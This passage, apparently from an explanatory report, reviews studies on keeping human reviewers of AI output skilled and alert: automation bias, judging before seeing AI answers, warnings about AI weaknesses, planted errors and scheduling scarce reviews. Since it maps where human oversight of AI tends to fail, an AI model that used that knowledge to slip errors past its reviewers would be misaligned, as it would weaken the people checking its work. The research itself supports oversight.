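Interface details also affect how carefully people scrutinise an AI. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions prompted people to examine the AI's reasoning, while showing people the AI's past performance seemed to make them follow it more, even when it was wrong.

Answering first doesn't protect people from the AI's influence once they see its answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' own assessments with the ones they gave after seeing an AI's. It measured how far they moved:

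weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight in the study was 0.51, so pathologists moved about halfway on average. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether it was better or worse than their own, and seemed to do so more under time pressure. Averaging two estimates can improve accuracy when their errors are unrelated, but it also means that the pathologists were not picking out the cases where the AI was wrong.

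Keeping a reviewer's unaided first answers is still useful because the organisation can compare them with the AI's over hundreds of cases, show the reviewer the results, and notice if the reviewer's unaided answers get worse. But people may put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming, as the kidney specialists in the GPT-5 trial perhaps did.

The main drawback of having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer is the extra time. Suppose a case takes six minutes to judge alone and two minutes to review with the AI's answer. Judging every case first would take about eight minutes per case, which is longer than working without AI. Judging first in only one case out of ten would bring the average down to 2.6 minutes.

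Another approach is to have the AI respond to the person's reasoning. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared two assistants for investment decisions. One recommended trades, and the other built on the reasoning participants had already written down. The second improved decisions more, and its users better understood the risks they were taking. Those who received recommendations were often confident beforehand but dissatisfied with the outcome. Like the results for forcing functions, these concern the decision at hand and don't show whether anyone kept or gained a skill.

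### Delayed and rationed help

The chess-club and school experiments support rationing help for learners, since answers on demand reduced learning while hints did little or no harm. Withholding good help from professionals, however, may harm their patients or clients.

Withholding only the AI's unreliable answers is one way to limit the damage. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. Each judged three cases alone, then six more with AI predictions. Some saw every prediction, and others saw only the accurate ones. Hiding the inaccurate predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more conditions, perhaps because they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A hospital would have trouble matching this result, because its software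 can't identify and hide errors made with high confidence.

*AI Watchdog* mentions research in which showing people part of an AI's solution made them less likely to accept wrong answers, but showing the complete solution worked better. A full solution lets a reviewer find the step where it goes wrong, but it may leave a student with no reason to attempt the problem. An arrangement that helps reviewers catch errors can therefore be bad for training future reviewers.

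### Telling reviewers where the AI is weak

Reviewers who know which cases an AI tends to get wrong can concentrate on those. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge from details such as age, education and job whether someone earned more than $80,000. Participants had 10 practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and found out after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

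| What participants saw | Average score | Lead over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | −2.0 |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% | −1.0 |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% | −0.4 |
| Prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% | +2.5 |
| Prediction, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | +1.5 |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and their averages were slightly above the AI's score. But a lead of 2.5 points is just one case in 40, and Behzad and colleagues tested the groups only against people without AI, whom they had recruited separately. The group that saw only the prediction and outcome feedback did not match the AI.

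The researchers paired half of the AI's errors with a low confidence or accuracy figure and the other half with a misleadingly high one. When shown either figure, people overrode more of the errors with a low one and accepted more of those with a high one. So warnings about an AI's weaknesses help only as far as they are accurate. The figures for the AI's accuracy on similar people came from a second model, which was trained to predict the AI's mistakes and was right only 66% of the time.

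People also find it hard to work out an AI's weak points themselves. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) reports that only half the participants in an earlier study correctly described where the AI did much better or worse than people. The researchers therefore developed a way to write the descriptions automatically. But descriptions don't always help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), teaching people a language model's failure patterns made them better at predicting its failures in 10 subjects and worse in four. Some patterns may be harder to recognise in a new question.

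Rieger and colleagues (2025) found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a dynamic control task, where conditions change as people work. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* also recommends explaining weaknesses. It suggests using simple labels such as "low" and "high" confidence because people often struggle with percentages, although percentages did help Behzad's participants a little.

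Explanations of individual answers can improve or worsen people's understanding of a task. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study of 160 people, incorrect explanations that accompanied correct advice led people to adopt faulty reasoning, and they knew less about how to do the task afterwards. This is an experimental example of mis-skilling, and a company that checked only whether the AI's answers were right would have missed the cause.

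Jourdan (2024) found that explanations improved radiologists' learning and helped prevent them from learning the wrong thing from faulty AI output. Some radiologists also learned from the mistakes of a poor system, which is rare direct evidence that people can learn from an AI's errors. But checking an explanation takes effort. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance across five experiments with 731 people only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem.

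Someone has to test the AI on each type of case, and again after every update, to produce a useful list of its weaknesses. The list may also make people lose skill faster on the cases where the AI is reliable.

### Regular work without AI

The most obvious way to stay able to work without AI is to keep doing it. Greengrass recommends periodic tests without AI as part of BRACE, a proposed framework for clinical software. Between tests, the software would prompt clinicians to verify its output in selected cases and leave them enough of the reasoning to maintain their skill. Greengrass predicts that the amount of reasoning clinicians do while using AI will be associated with how well they later perform without it, but this prediction still needs testing.

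The colonoscopy studies don't show how much unaided work endoscopists need to keep their skills. The Japanese and Polish endoscopists both did some of their work without AI, but only the Polish endoscopists' results fell. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided work, so we don't know whether one case in ten would be enough.

Patients bear part of the burden when endoscopists practise without AI. At the US veterans' hospitals that received AI, adenoma detection rose by 4.2 percentage points. If the gain is proportional to use, endoscopists who went without AI for a fifth of the procedures in which they now use it would lose about 0.8 points of that gain. Practising on simulated or past cases would avoid this loss, but it takes up working time.

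A small model by Heydari suggests that the choice of cases also matters. It has 25 equally common types of case. The AI solves 20 of them and always fails on the other five. A person starts out able to solve 11, only one of which is among the AI's failures. If they follow the AI, they learn only types that the AI can solve, while if they try each case first and then get feedback, they can learn any type.

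After learning 17 types, each person scores 68% alone. But the one who followed the AI can solve only one of the five types the AI fails on, while the one who worked independently can solve 2.7 on average. If each person now attempts problems independently of the AI, and the team always keeps a correct answer when it has one, the first person's team is right 84% of the time and the second person's 91%. The difference in what the two people learned is an assumption of the model, but the example shows how two reviewers could get the same score on an ordinary test of unaided skill even though one is much more useful for catching the AI's errors.

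Testing people without AI can also make them cautious. Greengrass wants the records of clinicians' reasoning kept out of performance evaluations, because people who fear a bad report may hide their doubts. Keeping them out makes the records more useful for learning, but less useful to a manager who needs to know whether a particular doctor can still work without AI.

### Planted errors

An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by inserting known errors into the work they review. Airports have long done something similar, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command in Claude Code used the same idea, though only once per person.

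When an AI is rarely wrong, planting errors among its outputs makes it quicker to measure how often a reviewer catches them. Estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes up to about 96 errors. Someone who reads 50 outputs a day from an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 would need eight years to see that many natural errors, but only about a year if two errors were planted each week.

Planted errors can also give reviewers immediate, accurate feedback, even in fields where the truth normally takes years to emerge, because whoever planted the error knows the right answer. That should help reviewers learn, but only about the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A reviewer might become good at spotting changed doses, for example, while still missing subtler faults in the AI's reasoning.

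Planting two errors a week would raise the error rate this reviewer faces from 0.1% to about 0.9%. If the reviewer considers missing an error and flagging a correct output equally bad, flagging becomes worthwhile when what they see is about 111 times as likely to appear in a wrong output as in a correct one, down from 999 times. They should therefore catch more real errors, but they will also question more correct outputs.

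A reviewer who doesn't know which errors are planted may also come to think badly of the AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) put errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams an AI drew for 577 people. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. Those rates are far above 0.9%, so the effect on reviewers might be small. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted should reduce it. The organisation must also make sure it removes every planted error before it reaches a patient or customer.

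Heydari points out that reviewers may miss a planted error because of low effort rather than low ability. To tell which, Heydari proposes offering randomly chosen reviewers a reward for careful checking and seeing whether they catch more errors, but reports no results from such a test. It is still unclear whether regular planted errors keep reviewers of modern AI skilled over several years.

### Where to send scarce reviewers

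When an organisation can't review everything, it has to choose which work its experts see. Heydari simulates this choice in a process with three stages, such as a technical assessment, a resource assessment and a compliance check. Four cases arrive in each period. Each stage has its own AI, which does the work, and its own human specialist. A case succeeds only if all three stages are right, and between them the specialists have time to review only one stage of one case per period.

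At the start, each AI is right 60% of the time and each specialist corrects 40% of the errors they review. If a_A, a_B and a_C are the accuracies of the three AIs and h_A is the share of errors that the specialist at stage A corrects, the expected output in a period when stage A gets the review is

4 × a_A × a_B × a_C + (1 − a_A) × h_A × a_B × a_C − cost

The first part is the number of cases that would succeed anyway, 4 × 0.6³ = 0.864. The second is the chance that the review rescues a case, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.058. Each review also takes the specialist away from other duties, which loses the equivalent of 0.083 of a successful case. The first review therefore loses more than it gains that day, and is worthwhile only because of what the specialist and the AI learn.

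Each review has a 25% chance of raising the specialist's correction rate, first from 40% to 65% and then to 90%. Each correction has an 80% chance of improving that stage's AI, first from 60% accuracy to 75% and then to 90%. The first review therefore has a 12.8% chance of improving the AI (0.4 chance of an error × 0.4 chance of correction × 0.8). With a specialist who corrects 90% of errors, the chance is 28.8%, so training the specialist more than doubles the rate at which the AI improves.

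Heydari compared several ways of assigning the reviews over 30 periods, counting each period 3% less than the one before.

| How the organisation assigns reviews | Successful cases, after costs |
|---|---|
| At random | 26.30 |
| In a fixed rotation | 26.60 |
| By the best schedule set in advance | 26.62 |
| By the best policy that responds to learning | 29.15 |
| By a simple priority rule | 29.15 |

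The best responsive policy produced 10.9% more than random assignment and 9.5% more than the best fixed schedule, while using slightly fewer reviews. If the specialist at stage A has become very good but the AI there is still at 60%, the policy keeps sending reviews to stage A, where a correction is now likely, and moves on once that AI improves. A fixed schedule can allow for the average time this takes, but it can't adjust when the AI improves earlier or later than that.

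By studying the best policy, Heydari found a simple rule that keeps 99.998% of its gain over the fixed schedule:

1. Review the stage whose AI is currently least accurate.
2. If there is a tie, choose the stage whose specialist corrects the most errors.
3. Stop once every AI has reached its highest level. In the last period, review only if the correction itself is worth the cost.

Staff could follow this rule without running the simulation, but they would need to know how accurate each AI is and what share of errors each specialist corrects. They could estimate both by checking samples and planting errors.

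The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumptions. Responding to progress added 2.53 successful cases to the best fixed schedule when both people and the AI could learn, 1.04 when only the AI could, and almost none when only people could. The gain over random assignment fell from 10.9% to 2.8% if each stage's output was useful by itself. It rose to 30% with five necessary stages instead of three, partly because so few cases succeeded to begin with. When the five-stage version used more accurate AIs to keep the overall success rate the same as with three stages, the gain stayed at about 11%.

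Heydari chose the numbers for illustration, and no organisation has tested the rule in practice. The simulation assumes that the organisation always knows everyone's current ability and already has a working system for turning corrections into better AI. Its reviewers never replace a right answer with a wrong one, so they can't damage the results or the training data the way real reviewers sometimes do.

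The simulated specialists also never forget anything, so the third step of the rule is safe in the model but risky elsewhere. An organisation that stopped all reviews once its AIs were performing well would end its specialists' practice when Bainbridge expected it to matter most. If skill fades, some reviews are worth keeping for practice alone, even when the corrections no longer justify the effort.
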